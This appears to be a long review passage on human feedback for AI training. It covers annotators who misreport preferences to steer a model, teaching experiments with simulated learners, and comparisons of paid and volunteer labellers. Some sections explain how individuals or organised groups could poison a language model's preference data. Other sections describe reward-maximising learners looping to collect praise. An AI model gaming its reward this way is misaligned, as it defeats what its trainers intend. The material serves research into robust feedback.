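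A single person can do much more damage than this in the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct. All the other annotators mildly prefer one option. The manipulator claims an extreme preference for a feature of the rival option, though nobody, including the manipulator, cares about that feature. This false claim outweighs all the honest ones combined. The manipulator gains almost nothing, while everyone else loses nearly all the benefit of the system.

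Fully preventing strategic reporting can lead to much worse choices. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting implies that a deterministic strategyproof method must either let one fixed person decide or only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose the first of ten annotators decides, and values option A at 1 and option B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, which has a total value of 1, although B has a total value of 9.99. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* annotators, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best system, and that choosing at random doesn't help.

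They therefore settle for a three-step method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, that leaves only a small gain from lying. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that makes a person's labels most probable.

1. Estimate separately, from each annotator's labels, how much that person values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across annotators for each feature, much as in the example with the five settings.
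3. Choose the system that does best under the least favourable values within the margins of error.

The upper bound on what an annotator can gain by lying falls as each annotator labels more pairs, roughly halving when the number of labels quadruples. Lying can still help an annotator because the method estimates people's preferences from a limited number of labels, and those estimates can be wrong.

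The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The developer must know in advance which features matter, and each person's preference must be a weighted sum of them. The labels must cover the whole range of systems that a lie could produce. The developer must also be able to adjust every feature independently, for instance by making answers warmer without making them less detailed. This last assumption excludes the choice between styles A and B, where the first annotator gained by lying because more detail came with less warmth.

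The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60% of annotators mildly dislike jokes and 40% love them, it removes the jokes, even if the second group loses far more than the first gains. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible system as annotators and labels increase, but the proof seems to require tastes to lie fairly evenly on both sides of the average, so adding annotators with the same split over jokes wouldn't bring the jokes back. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes a similar compromise with a different method, which limits but doesn't eliminate what a group can gain by misreporting.

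### Learning whom to trust

A developer could also give more weight to annotators who turn out to be right. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) models annotators who report the probability that one answer is better, and a developer who later finds out which answer customers preferred. After each round, the developer reduces each annotator's weight in proportion to the squared difference between the annotator's report and the outcome.

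This rule reduces the weight of annotators who exaggerate. Suppose an annotator believes there is a 73% chance that customers will prefer the rhyming poem. An honest report has an average squared error of about 0.20, and a report of 100% has one of 0.27. With five annotators, 100 rounds and the penalty that Hao and Duan recommend, someone who always exaggerated this much would end up with about 40% of an honest annotator's weight. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is an annotator's best strategy under the rule and that, over many rounds, the combined reports become about as accurate as those of the best annotator. A plain average never becomes that accurate, because it gives the worst annotator as much weight as the best.

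The proof requires the developer to learn which option customers preferred in every pair, but a developer with that information could train on it directly. The proof also treats an annotator's preference as a forecast of what customers will like. Someone who prefers the looser poem but knows that most customers don't will keep more weight by reporting the customers' taste. That may suit a company that wants to please the majority, but minority views will either go unreported or lose weight.

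Hao and Duan's model assumes that annotators value the weight given to their feedback for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real people care about what the final system does. An annotator with a cause might label honestly for months to gain weight, then use it to sway the system on the one topic that matters to them.

The difference in motive also changes the effect of a median rule. Hao and Duan's annotators don't mind what the result is as long as the system uses their report. Under a median rule, they all converge on a common answer, which may be nobody's real opinion. The same rule kept the five people with caution settings honest because they cared which setting was chosen.

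Hao and Duan tested their rule only in simulations, with randomly generated preferences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends the approach to crowdworkers who may misreport to gain influence or payment, and to platforms that can't afford to ask many workers at once.

### Whether people do this

To benefit from false labels, the annotator who pretended to dislike warmth would have to know how the developer combines labels, roughly what the other annotators prefer, and which styles the system might adopt. Most crowdworkers probably know none of this. Many may not even keep close track of their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences.

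The reward for lying is usually tiny as well. If 1,000 annotators label equal shares, each supplies 0.1% of the labels, so a lie changes the system about as little as an honest label does. But a false label takes no longer to give than an honest one, so even a small reward may be enough to motivate lying. An organised group could also have more influence than an individual. If 100 of the 1,000 annotators are volunteers for the same cause and agree on how to label, they control 10% of the labels.

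Developers may make manipulation easier when they try to improve feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing annotators, between rounds of training, how the current model behaves, and notes that this may also show them how their preferences influence it. That would help both people who want to teach the model well and people who want to steer it.

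There is good evidence that users adjust their feedback when they expect it to affect what they get. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. They told a random half to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that their behaviour would help researchers learn about people's taste in music. Having this small stake changed the first group's behaviour on almost every measure.

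The researchers also varied what people believed about the algorithm. Participants who were told that its recommendations were based mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that they were based mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked so they wouldn't get too much of the same, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

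Most of this looks more like the paperclip maker's teaching than like sabotage, because these users are trying to help the algorithm give them good recommendations. Still, a listener who hides a fondness for a cheesy song leaves a false record. This does little harm while the record affects only that listener's recommendations, but a developer who trained one model for everyone on such records would underestimate how much people like cheesy songs.

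The evidence on preference labels is much weaker. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs. Hao and Duan suggest that someone rating a language model's answers might give a 0 or a 10 to move the overall rating toward their own view. They compare this with weather forecasters, who may deliberately overstate the chance of rain. Nobody seems to have published a case of annotators steering a language model with false preferences. This would be hard to spot, because a manipulator's labels look just like those of someone with unusual taste.

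### Carelessness, manipulation and indifference

Careless and manipulative annotators both produce wrong labels, but they harm a model in different ways. Suppose again that 73% of careful annotators prefer the rhyming goldfish poem. If one annotator in ten flips a coin, the rhyming poem's share falls to 71%. If one in ten always votes for the looser poem to push the model that way, it falls to 66%. Annotators who flip coins can't put the looser poem ahead except by luck, however many there are, but manipulators can once they make up 32% of the annotators.

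Collecting more labels averages out random answers but does not remove manipulation. The usual quality checks can miss it too. A manipulator can give the same false answer both times in a self-consistency check, or answer every golden question about spreadsheets correctly and lie only about poems.

An annotator who is paid per label and has no stake in the model gains nothing by steering it. Once they have read both answers, an honest label takes no more effort than a false one, so they may well give it. But they also have little incentive to be honest. Wolitzky raises a similar doubt about models in which a sender gets the same payoff from every message, because any slight preference between the messages might then decide what the sender says. An annotator might likewise choose the button nearer the cursor, or the label they guess the reviewer wants to see.

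Annotators can sometimes earn more by guessing than by judging carefully. Suppose an annotator's bonus depends on agreement with reviewers from a group in which 73% prefer the looser poem. A careful annotator from the rhyme-loving public will agree with them 39% of the time, while one who always picks the looser poem will agree 73% of the time without reading either poem. This is also strategic feedback, although the annotator is trying to increase their pay and doesn't care what happens to the model.

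If the reviewers faithfully apply the company's written instructions, an annotator who learns to predict them is doing the job. But if the company wants to know what the public prefers, it ends up paying many annotators to repeat the opinions of a few reviewers. Economists have proposed instead paying people according to how their answers relate to one another's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists this approach, known as peer prediction, among the ways to reward honesty when nobody knows the right answer.

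## Experiments with people teaching a learner

The woman who wanted paperclips and staples could teach her robot well because she knew how it would interpret her choices, which most people who teach an AI system have to guess. In several experiments, researchers had people teach a learner, often promised them a small bonus if it did well, and recorded what they did. The teachers paid attention and wanted the learner to succeed, but they often gave feedback that the learner's algorithm wasn't built to use.

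### A simulated kitchen robot

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could turn left or right, and could pick up, put down and use objects such as eggs and a bowl. Players could drag the mouse up to reward Sophie or down to punish it, on a scale from −1 to 1, but they couldn't give it instructions. They could click on an object first to show that the feedback was about that object.

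Players trained the robot for as long as they liked. The experimenter then tested how much of the recipe it could complete alone and paid the player between 5 and 10 dollars depending on the result, which gave the players a small stake in the learner. All but one of them taught it to bake the cake.

Sophie used Q-learning, a standard learning method that estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation. The method credits each reward to the action the robot has just taken. With the settings in this study, a reward of 1 would raise an action's estimate from 0 to 0.3 if the estimated future reward was 0.

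Many players used rewards to suggest what the robot, Sophie, should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it was still empty on the shelf in front of her. There was nothing to praise yet, so the player could only have meant "use this". If Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf when the player rewards the bowl, the algorithm treats the hint as praise for that wasted move and raises its estimate of the move's value.

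On average, 69.8% of a player's messages were rewards rather than punishments. Most players gave more rewards than punishments even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several players said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Players may also have given up on punishments because the robot didn't visibly react to them.

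Players changed how they taught as they came to understand the robot. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to fall off during the session. Players said they gave more rewards once they realised their feedback was working, even though the robot showed no immediate response. Many also stopped clicking on particular objects after correctly noticing that it made no difference, since the algorithm ignored those clicks. But Q-learning benefits most from rewards early in training, when these players gave the fewest.

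According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, the players' strategies greatly affected how long the robot took to learn. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore redesigned the robot to suit its teachers. MacQuarrie (2012) summarises the results from their 2008 paper, *Teachable robots*. When players had a separate way to send guidance, the robot needed 39% fewer actions to learn the recipe. In another version, the robot looked at objects for longer when its algorithm was uncertain, and players gave more guidance at those moments and less at others. A version that undid its last action after a punishment also learned faster.

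In another version, players could address a reward to the robot itself. They then sent about as many negative messages as positive ones, which fits the idea that some of the earlier praise was meant as encouragement.

The original study was small, and a software fault interrupted four of the players. Every player was offered the same bonus, so the study can't show whether the bonus improved their teaching. It shows that people with a reason to teach well may still send messages that the learner misreads, and that changing the learner can help a great deal.

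### Rewards as messages

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked how people expect a learner to interpret their feedback. A dog might see a biscuit as a reward and try to collect as many as possible, or it might see the biscuit as a message that its last step was right. If the task is to press a lever once, the dog learns the same thing either way, so the researchers designed a task in which the two interpretations would lead to different actions.

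A virtual dog starts in one corner of a grid of nine tiles and has to reach the house in the opposite corner by taking four steps along a path, without entering the garden. Suppose the owner gives a biscuit for each correct step and nothing for a step back. If the dog treats each biscuit as a sign that the step was correct, it walks to the house and gets four biscuits. But a dog trained to maximize biscuits can step forward and back on the path instead, collecting five in ten steps and more for as long as it stays out of the house.

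A loop like this is called a positive reward cycle. The owner can break it by rewarding the dog only for reaching the house, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel out the biscuits.

Across three studies, Ho and colleagues had 540 people train a learner over ten short "game days". The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were told that their bonus would depend on how well the learner did alone afterwards. The learner was shown as a dog and controlled by one of six algorithms. Four were designed to maximise reward, and two used the feedback to work out which route the teacher had in mind.

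People taught all six learners to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the two message-reading learners to the house. The reward maximisers tended to walk back and forth collecting praise. The better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the less success people generally had in training it. The pattern was the same in one of the studies where the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without treading on a white carpet.

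A simulated teacher could train all six algorithms, including the other four, by giving a large reward for reaching the house by the path and punishing backward steps and steps into the garden. The workers had a financial reason to find a strategy like this, and could see the learner going back and forth. Yet those teaching a reward-maximising learner didn't cut their rewards for steps along the way any more than those teaching a message-reading one.

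This doesn't necessarily conflict with the kitchen study, in which 17 of 18 people successfully trained a reward maximiser. Sophie's algorithm was of a simpler type that Ho and colleagues also found easier to train, and the kitchen players could continue for as long as they liked. Baking may also offer fewer loops, since flour can't be taken back out of the bowl.

In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, the dog followed a script and improved regardless of the feedback it received. The researchers again told participants that their bonus, of up to 75 cents on top of a dollar, would depend on the dog's solo performance. The 37 participants whose data the researchers used clearly watched the dog, because their ratings of its ability closely matched its true ability (the average correlation was 0.95). But all 37 rated themselves as better than middling at training it, even though their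 feedback had no effect.

A bonus or a stake can make someone look closely at what a system does, but it doesn't help them understand how the system uses their feedback. If the results are good, they may conclude that a useless method works.

People reduced their rewards as the dog improved. In a longer version of the experiment, after the dog had behaved perfectly for seven days, the rewards for a full loop through the garden no longer added up to a clearly positive total. But people still rewarded the correct steps along the path, so other loops could have had a positive total.

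Ho and colleagues also ran versions that paid participants a fixed fee with no bonus. In the first, people judged single steps by 24 dogs, and 36 of 39 gave feedback that would have created a profitable loop. The researchers counted a longer loop only if the person's answers about what dogs like implied that the dog would enjoy it. They then repeated the task with 80 more people. Half could give only physical rewards and punishments, such as a rub or a shock, and half could give only praise or scolding. In the first group, 36 of 40 people created loops, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

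The habit appeared both with and without a bonus. The tasks differed too much to compare directly, but the habit seems to come from how people normally teach rather than from indifference to the result.

This habit makes sense with human learners. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) cites evidence that people can teach each other simple concepts by example nearly as well as possible. People receiving feedback also look for its message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys the intended message to work as well as a harmful one.

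A learner that looks for messages still has to identify what kind of teacher it has. In the fixed-fee task with 39 people, 15 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A learner that treated the second group's rewards as approval of each step would learn the wrong route. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) gives such findings as a reason to build learners that try to infer people's teaching strategies and goals.

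### Praise that depends on past behaviour

A teacher's response to an action can also change with what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. They told each worker that the dog started out bad, alright or good at this, and showed examples. The bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, the alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route.

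For two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how people responded to its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average response was 9.8, which is mild praise, if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good. The last two averages weren't reliably different from each other, but both were reliably lower than the first, so people were judging the step partly by whether it was an improvement.

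MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the value of the learner's usual behaviour from s. Suppose the trainer values crossing the green tiles at 0, the detour at 6 and the shortest route at 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for the bad dog and −4 for the good one.

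The alright dog always took the detour, so the advantage would be zero, yet people gave it clear criticism. They may have been losing patience because the dog wasn't improving, and the formula doesn't account for impatience.

A learner that treats feedback as a fixed score can return to worse behaviour when its teacher praises it less as it improves. Suppose the dog has been crossing the green tiles, and the trainer gives it a 6 when it takes a detour instead. The dog then finds the shortest route, and the trainer gives it 10, then 8, 4 and 0 as it masters the route and no longer needs praise. The shortest route now averages 5.5, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average goes back to the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that an existing algorithm, TAMER, can unlearn good behaviour for this reason.

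Their own algorithm, COACH, treats each message as a correction to current behaviour. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Silence changes nothing, so it does no harm if the trainer goes quiet from tiredness. In the example, the first three messages make the shortest route more likely and the fourth has no effect. The researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a physical robot.

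Preference labels avoid some of these problems because even a generous judge has to choose one of two answers, and the same judge compares both at the same moment. Thumbs-up ratings lack these safeguards. A shopkeeper who is used to wrong formulas might give a thumbs-up to a clumsy one that works, then give the same formula a thumbs-down a year later, after getting used to better ones. Both ratings would be sincere, but a developer who pooled them as if they measured the same thing would learn little from them.

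### Beliefs about what the learner can do

A preference label can still depend on what the judge expects of the learner. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. In a video where the car drives perfectly, the cliff road looks better. But if the car will often make mistakes after training, a label that favours the cliff road may lead it to drive over the edge.

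In a simplified version, a safe choice is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a win worth 10 or a loss worth −10. If the trained system will win only 40% of the time, the risky choice is worth −2 on average, but a judge who assumes perfect play will still prefer it. A judge who underrates a system that would win 90% of the time will prefer the safe choice and give up an average gain of 8.

The paper also proves a limit on the damage in a simple setting where the labels contain no noise and the trained system obeys all of them. If the judge misjudges the value of one action by δ, the cost is at most

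$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that each step carries compared with the one before it. If γ is 0.9, the trained system can lose up to ten times the size of the original misjudgement.

To test whether such beliefs affect real labels, the researchers recruited 259 people through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid participants for studies. They randomly assigned people to watch a video of a simulated car driving safely, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

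People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no video.

There is some reason to doubt this result. Only 146 people passed the quality checks, and the researchers kept 46 of them in each group and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. They applied these filters after people had watched the videos, so the videos could have influenced which people and answers remained.

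In simulations, the researchers had a program label routes across a grid with cliffs, sometimes with a mistaken belief about how often the learner moved at random. When the learner never moved at random, labels based on the correct belief led to an average score of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for labels that assumed random moves half the time. When the learner did move at random half the time, labels based on the correct belief led to −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels that assumed no random moves. Correct beliefs usually gave the best result, but when the learner moved at random 10% of the time, labels that assumed no random moves did better.

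These results suggest that people who use a system regularly may have an advantage. A nurse who works with a triage assistant every day may know that it handles rashes well but often misses heart trouble. A crowdworker who sees one pair of answers at a time has little chance to learn this. But the nurse's advantage would come from her experience rather than her stake, and paid annotators could gain some of it by being shown how the current model behaves, as the paper recommends.

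### Teachers paid partly for what pupils learn

None of the experiments so far randomly gave some teachers a stake in the learner and others a fixed payment. In *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) did this with human pupils in 164 primary schools in Rwanda. Their experiment tested teaching in general, not feedback alone, since a teacher also has to turn up, explain things and run a class.

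In Rwanda, researchers randomly assigned 85 schools to a performance contract and 79 to a fixed one. Under the performance contract, the best fifth of upper-primary teachers in each district won 100,000 Rwandan francs, or about 15% of a year's salary. Under the fixed contract, every upper-primary teacher received 20,000 francs, so the average bonus was the same. Pupils' learning made up half of a teacher's performance score, and the teacher's attendance, lesson planning and classroom practice made up the rest.

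For the learning half of the score, the researchers compared each teacher's pupils with pupils who had started at a similar level, so that teachers of weaker classes could also win. They tested a random sample of pupils, including some who hadn't taken the previous test, which gave teachers less reason to concentrate on the children they expected to be tested.

Performance contracts could improve results by attracting better teachers or by making the same teachers work harder. To separate these two effects, Leaver and colleagues first randomly varied which contract the job advertisements offered. After the new teachers had been placed, the researchers randomly assigned the schools to contracts, so some teachers who had applied for fixed pay received performance pay, and vice versa. A retention bonus ensured that nobody lost money from the switch, and nobody turned down the new contract.

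The performance contract led newly recruited teachers to put in more effort, which raised their pupils' learning by an average of 0.11 standard deviations over two years. The effect was 0.06 in the first year, which could have been chance, and 0.16 in the second, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Adding the effect of the advertisements on who was recruited brought the second-year total to 0.20, though the recruitment effect wasn't statistically significant by itself. The estimated effect of the contract was smaller for teachers who already worked at the schools, but that difference could also have been chance.

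The contract raised new teachers' attendance by 8 percentage points, from just under 90%. Their classroom practice also improved, by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, although Leaver and colleagues caution that teachers might have improved only while an observer was in the room. The contract had no detectable effect on whether teachers prepared lesson plans, even though the plans counted towards the score.

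The trial gave some support to the common worry that performance pay attracts people who care mainly about money. In a game where new teachers could keep a sum of money or spend it on school supplies for pupils, those who had answered advertisements for performance pay gave away about 10 percentage points less of it. But their pupils learned at least as much as those of the other recruits. Teachers on performance contracts were no more likely to leave, with about 80% of new recruits in both groups still at their schools after a year.

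For AI training, the trial is encouraging evidence that paying people partly for a learner's progress can make them work harder. But the contract also rewarded attendance and classroom practice directly, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the stake in pupils' learning. The contract also depended on knowing which teacher had taught which pupils. When a thousand annotators label data for one model, it is harder to tell how much each of them contributed to its progress.

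## Direct comparisons of volunteers and paid workers

In Rwanda, the researchers assigned each teacher's contract. In most studies that compare volunteers with paid workers on labelling tasks, people chose their own group by answering either a job advertisement or an appeal for help. The volunteers were more accurate in several of these studies, sometimes by a wide margin, but they often also knew more about the subject or did a slightly different task.

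### Two large gaps in accuracy

Drafty is a publicly editable spreadsheet of computer science professors in the United States and Canada. Students use it to find supervisors, and departments use it to argue for new posts, so many visitors have some stake in its accuracy. *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) compared edits that unpaid visitors and paid workers made over the same six weeks in 2023.

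Wallace and colleagues hired 115 people through Prolific. Each had to find a professor at an assigned university who was missing from the list and fill in six facts. In the same period, 2,723 unpaid visitors used the spreadsheet. The researchers checked 341 of the visitors' edits and 340 of the paid workers' by hand. Of these, 96% of the visitors' edits were correct, compared with 76% of the paid workers'.

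| Entry | Unpaid visitors | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 98% | 94% |
| University | 98% | 98% |
| Year of joining | 94% | 50% |
| Research field | 96% | 63% |
| Bachelor's degree | 87% | 78% |
| Doctorate | 98% | 79% |

Visitors were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on the year a professor joined the university, which can be hard to find. They were 1.5 times as accurate on the research field, which takes some knowledge of computer science to identify. Each accuracy percentage is based on only 40 to 55 edits, and the difference on bachelor's degrees could have been due to chance.

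Some of the paid workers' mistakes seem to come from a lack of effort. Workers copied the wrong year from a professor's web page or left the bachelor's degree blank, and at least one entered a professor who doesn't exist. Other mistakes, such as confusing artificial intelligence with machine learning, seem more likely to come from a lack of knowledge.

Higher pay didn't improve accuracy, which was 79% among workers paid $8 an hour, 76% at $12 and 73% at $16. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The result fits the payoff equation, because the workers' wage didn't depend on how carefully they worked. But the workers chose which advertisement to answer, and in a survey those paid $8 rated their own knowledge of computer science slightly higher than the others did.

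A gap of almost the same size appeared in a project that the environmental charity Healthy Gulf ran to track the loss of Louisiana's coastal wetlands. The project showed people aerial photographs of 387 places and asked whether each contained a particular pattern, such as shoreline erosion or damage from oil and gas. In *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* (2022), Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues compared the answers of 835 volunteers and 156 Mechanical Turk workers with those of the charity's experts.

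Each group's answer was its majority vote. The volunteers' answers matched the experts' 89.6% of the time, while the paid workers' answers matched them 70.4% of the time. Because the pattern was usually absent, someone who always answered "no" would have scored 67.1%. The paid workers did better than coin-flipping, which would have scored about 50%, but their votes were hardly more useful than a constant "no".

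The volunteers also cast more votes per photograph, about 48 compared with the paid workers' 5, and a larger group can outvote its careless members. To correct for this, Gandhi and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the volunteers' votes the size of the paid group's. The volunteers' accuracy fell only to 86.5%.

Each paid worker received a flat 1.30 dollars for labelling as many photographs as they wished. They earned nothing extra for care or quantity, so the result may not hold for people paid by the label or by the hour. The researchers hoped the flat payment would discourage careless clicking, since anyone who only wanted the money could label one photograph and leave. Yet the workers labelled 106 photographs on average, and Gandhi and colleagues suspect that many clicked without looking. Perhaps the workers thought the charity would refuse to pay for a very short session.

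A few careless workers may account for much of the paid group's lower accuracy. A standard statistical method that gives unreliable voters less weight raised the paid workers' accuracy by 12.5 points, to 82.9%, but lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 6.7 points, to the same level. On a second set of photographs, the method made both groups less accurate, so it isn't dependable.

That second set is weaker evidence for the volunteers than it first appears. This time the paid workers cast more votes per photograph, about 22 to the volunteers' 8. The experts reviewed only the photographs on which the two groups disagreed, and agreed with the volunteers on 74.6% of them. But "no" was the right answer for 75.9%, so someone who always answered "no" would have been right slightly more often than the volunteers. The volunteers may have been right more often than the paid workers because they said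 "no" more readily, rather than because they were better at spotting erosion.

### Paid workers who kept up

Planet Hunters is a website where volunteers look for planets around other stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, which is called a transit, it blocks a little of the light, so a graph of the star's brightness dips for a few hours. For *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues gave 356 Mechanical Turk workers graphs that volunteers had already searched. Some of the graphs contained simulated transits, so the researchers knew the right answers.

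The researchers randomly assigned the workers to earn 8 cents a minute, 3.31 cents per graph or 1.97 cents per mark. They set these rates so that all three groups would earn roughly the same per hour, and no payment depended on accuracy.

Mao and colleagues used two measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of a person's marks that fall on a real transit, and recall is the share of real transits that the person marks. If there are ten transits and someone makes eight marks, five of them correct, the precision is 5/8 and the recall is 5/10. Someone who marks every wobble will have high recall and low precision, and someone who marks only the obvious dips will have the opposite. The F-score combines the two:

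$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F-scores below follow from the precision and recall that the researchers reported.

| Group | Precision | Recall | F-score | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.656 | 0.518 | 0.58 | about 50 |
| Paid by the minute | 0.713 | 0.497 | 0.59 | 35 |
| Paid by the graph | 0.660 | 0.454 | 0.54 | 21 |
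| Paid by the mark | 0.635 | 0.485 | 0.55 | 28 |

Workers paid by the minute did about as well as the volunteers, making fewer false marks but missing slightly more transits. Workers paid by the graph hurried and missed the most transits. Those paid by the mark made about 1.9 marks per graph, compared with about 1.4 in the other two paid groups, and more of their marks were wrong. Accuracy therefore differed about as much between payment schemes as between volunteers and the less accurate paid groups. The volunteers' 50 seconds may include time spent on extra questions that the paid workers didn't get.

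The economic models predict the direction of these differences but exaggerate their size. A purely selfish worker paid by the mark would have put the maximum of eight marks on every graph. When asked why they had stopped, many workers said they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some feared the researchers would reject it, which would hurt their chances of getting other jobs, and some seem to have wanted to do the task properly.

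The ranking also changed with difficulty, which Mao and colleagues measured by dividing the ordinary noise in a graph by the depth of the transit. At a ratio of 0.2 the dip is easy to see, while at 1 it can disappear into the noise. On the easiest graphs, workers paid by the minute or by the graph had higher precision than the volunteers. On the hardest, the volunteers had higher precision than workers paid by the graph or by the mark, and those paid by the graph missed far more transits than the volunteers. Planet Hunters attracts both casual visitors and dedicated amateur astronomers, which might explain why its volunteers made avoidable mistakes on easy graphs but did better than some paid workers on hard ones.

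Text tasks are closer to preference labelling, and volunteers have not clearly outperformed paid workers on them. In *Citizen Science for Mining the Biomedical Literature* (Tsueng, Nanis and colleagues, 2016), 212 volunteers highlighted the diseases named in 588 research abstracts. Some came from a community concerned with NGLY1 deficiency, a rare genetic disorder, and hoped the project would speed up research on it. The highlights made by at least 40% of an abstract's readers had an F-score of 0.836, compared with 0.875 for Mechanical Turk workers on the same task in an earlier study.

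Tsueng and colleagues consider the two results comparable, but note that the paid study could block poor performers, while the volunteer project blocked nobody, and that the two groups saw the rules in different forms. Most of the volunteers who answered a survey had heard of the project from a newspaper, so the score mostly reflects people without a personal connection to the disease. One member of the rare-disease community recruited a military academy, whose staff and students did about 10% of the work and presumably had much less at stake than the person who recruited them.

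*Lessons Learned from a Citizen Science Project for Natural Language Processing* (Klie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 98 volunteers judged whether one statement supported or opposed another, using a dataset that paid workers had already labelled. Accuracy was 92% for students recruited through university courses, 90% for people from academic mailing lists, 85% for those from Twitter and 69% for those from LinkedIn, of whom there were only four.

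These figures can't show that volunteers are better than paid workers, because the answers counted as correct were the paid workers' labels after somebody had resolved their disagreements. A volunteer who corrected a paid worker's mistake would have been marked wrong. Volunteers could also skip pairs they found difficult, which the paid workers couldn't, and Klie and colleagues left the skipped pairs out of the calculation.

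### Knowledge of the subject

Borromeo and Toyama (2016), in *An investigation of unpaid crowdsourcing*, ran two comparisons with very different results. In one, volunteers and paid workers labelled 418 student comments about a mathematics professor as positive, negative or neutral. The volunteers, recruited through social media posts and personal messages, had nothing obvious to gain from the result. They scored 76.3% and the paid workers 76.1%.

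In the other comparison, people had to copy details such as the title, authors and year from 70 research papers that members of a Japanese university laboratory had presented. The paid workers scored 27% and the volunteers scored 90%. The volunteers were 20 students and a professor from a database laboratory. The researchers describe them as potential beneficiaries because the project would produce a searchable index of the laboratory's papers.

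The volunteers with a stake did far better, but they could also read Japanese, and a third of the papers were in Japanese. Language can't explain the whole gap, because even if the paid workers got every Japanese paper wrong, their total implies that they were right on only about 41% of the English ones. About a fifth of the paid workers' responses were plainly spam. The laboratory members were also used to reading research papers, and colleagues had asked them for help, so they had advantages other than their stake and their Japanese.

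Expertise may also explain much of the gap on Drafty. Wallace and colleagues asked people to rate their knowledge of computer science from 1 to 5. Unpaid contributors averaged 3.8, while the three groups of paid workers averaged between 2.4 and 2.9. Somebody who works in the field may know a professor's specialism without looking it up.

The Drafty comparison can't show whether the visitors did better because they knew computer science or because they use the spreadsheet. If their knowledge explains the result, an AI company could get the same quality by paying computer scientists, but if their use of the spreadsheet explains it, paid computer scientists might still work carelessly.

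### Self-selection

Unpaid people can outperform paid workers even when they have no stake. In *To Play or Not to Play*, Krause and Kizilcec (2015) turned two labelling tasks into online games and also offered them as paid jobs on the platform CrowdFlower. In the simple task, people typed a word to describe a picture. In the harder one, they read a short text and wrote a question that it answered, as in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

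Krause and Kizilcec took ten responses from each of 50 people in every group and had judges rate them from 0 to 1 without knowing who had written them. On the harder task, players averaged 0.92 and paid workers 0.78. Players and paid workers did not differ reliably on the picture task. The players had come to a gaming website for entertainment, and people who play such games rarely know that they are doing a labelling task. The players had no reason to care what happened to their answers.

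The researchers suggest that self-selection was stricter among the players than among the paid workers. A player who dislikes writing questions closes the game, while a paid worker may carry on for the money. In ten days, the picture game attracted 837 players and the question game only 238, although users of the gaming sites rated the two games similarly. Points and competition may also have made the players try harder, and the experiment can't separate that effect from self-selection.

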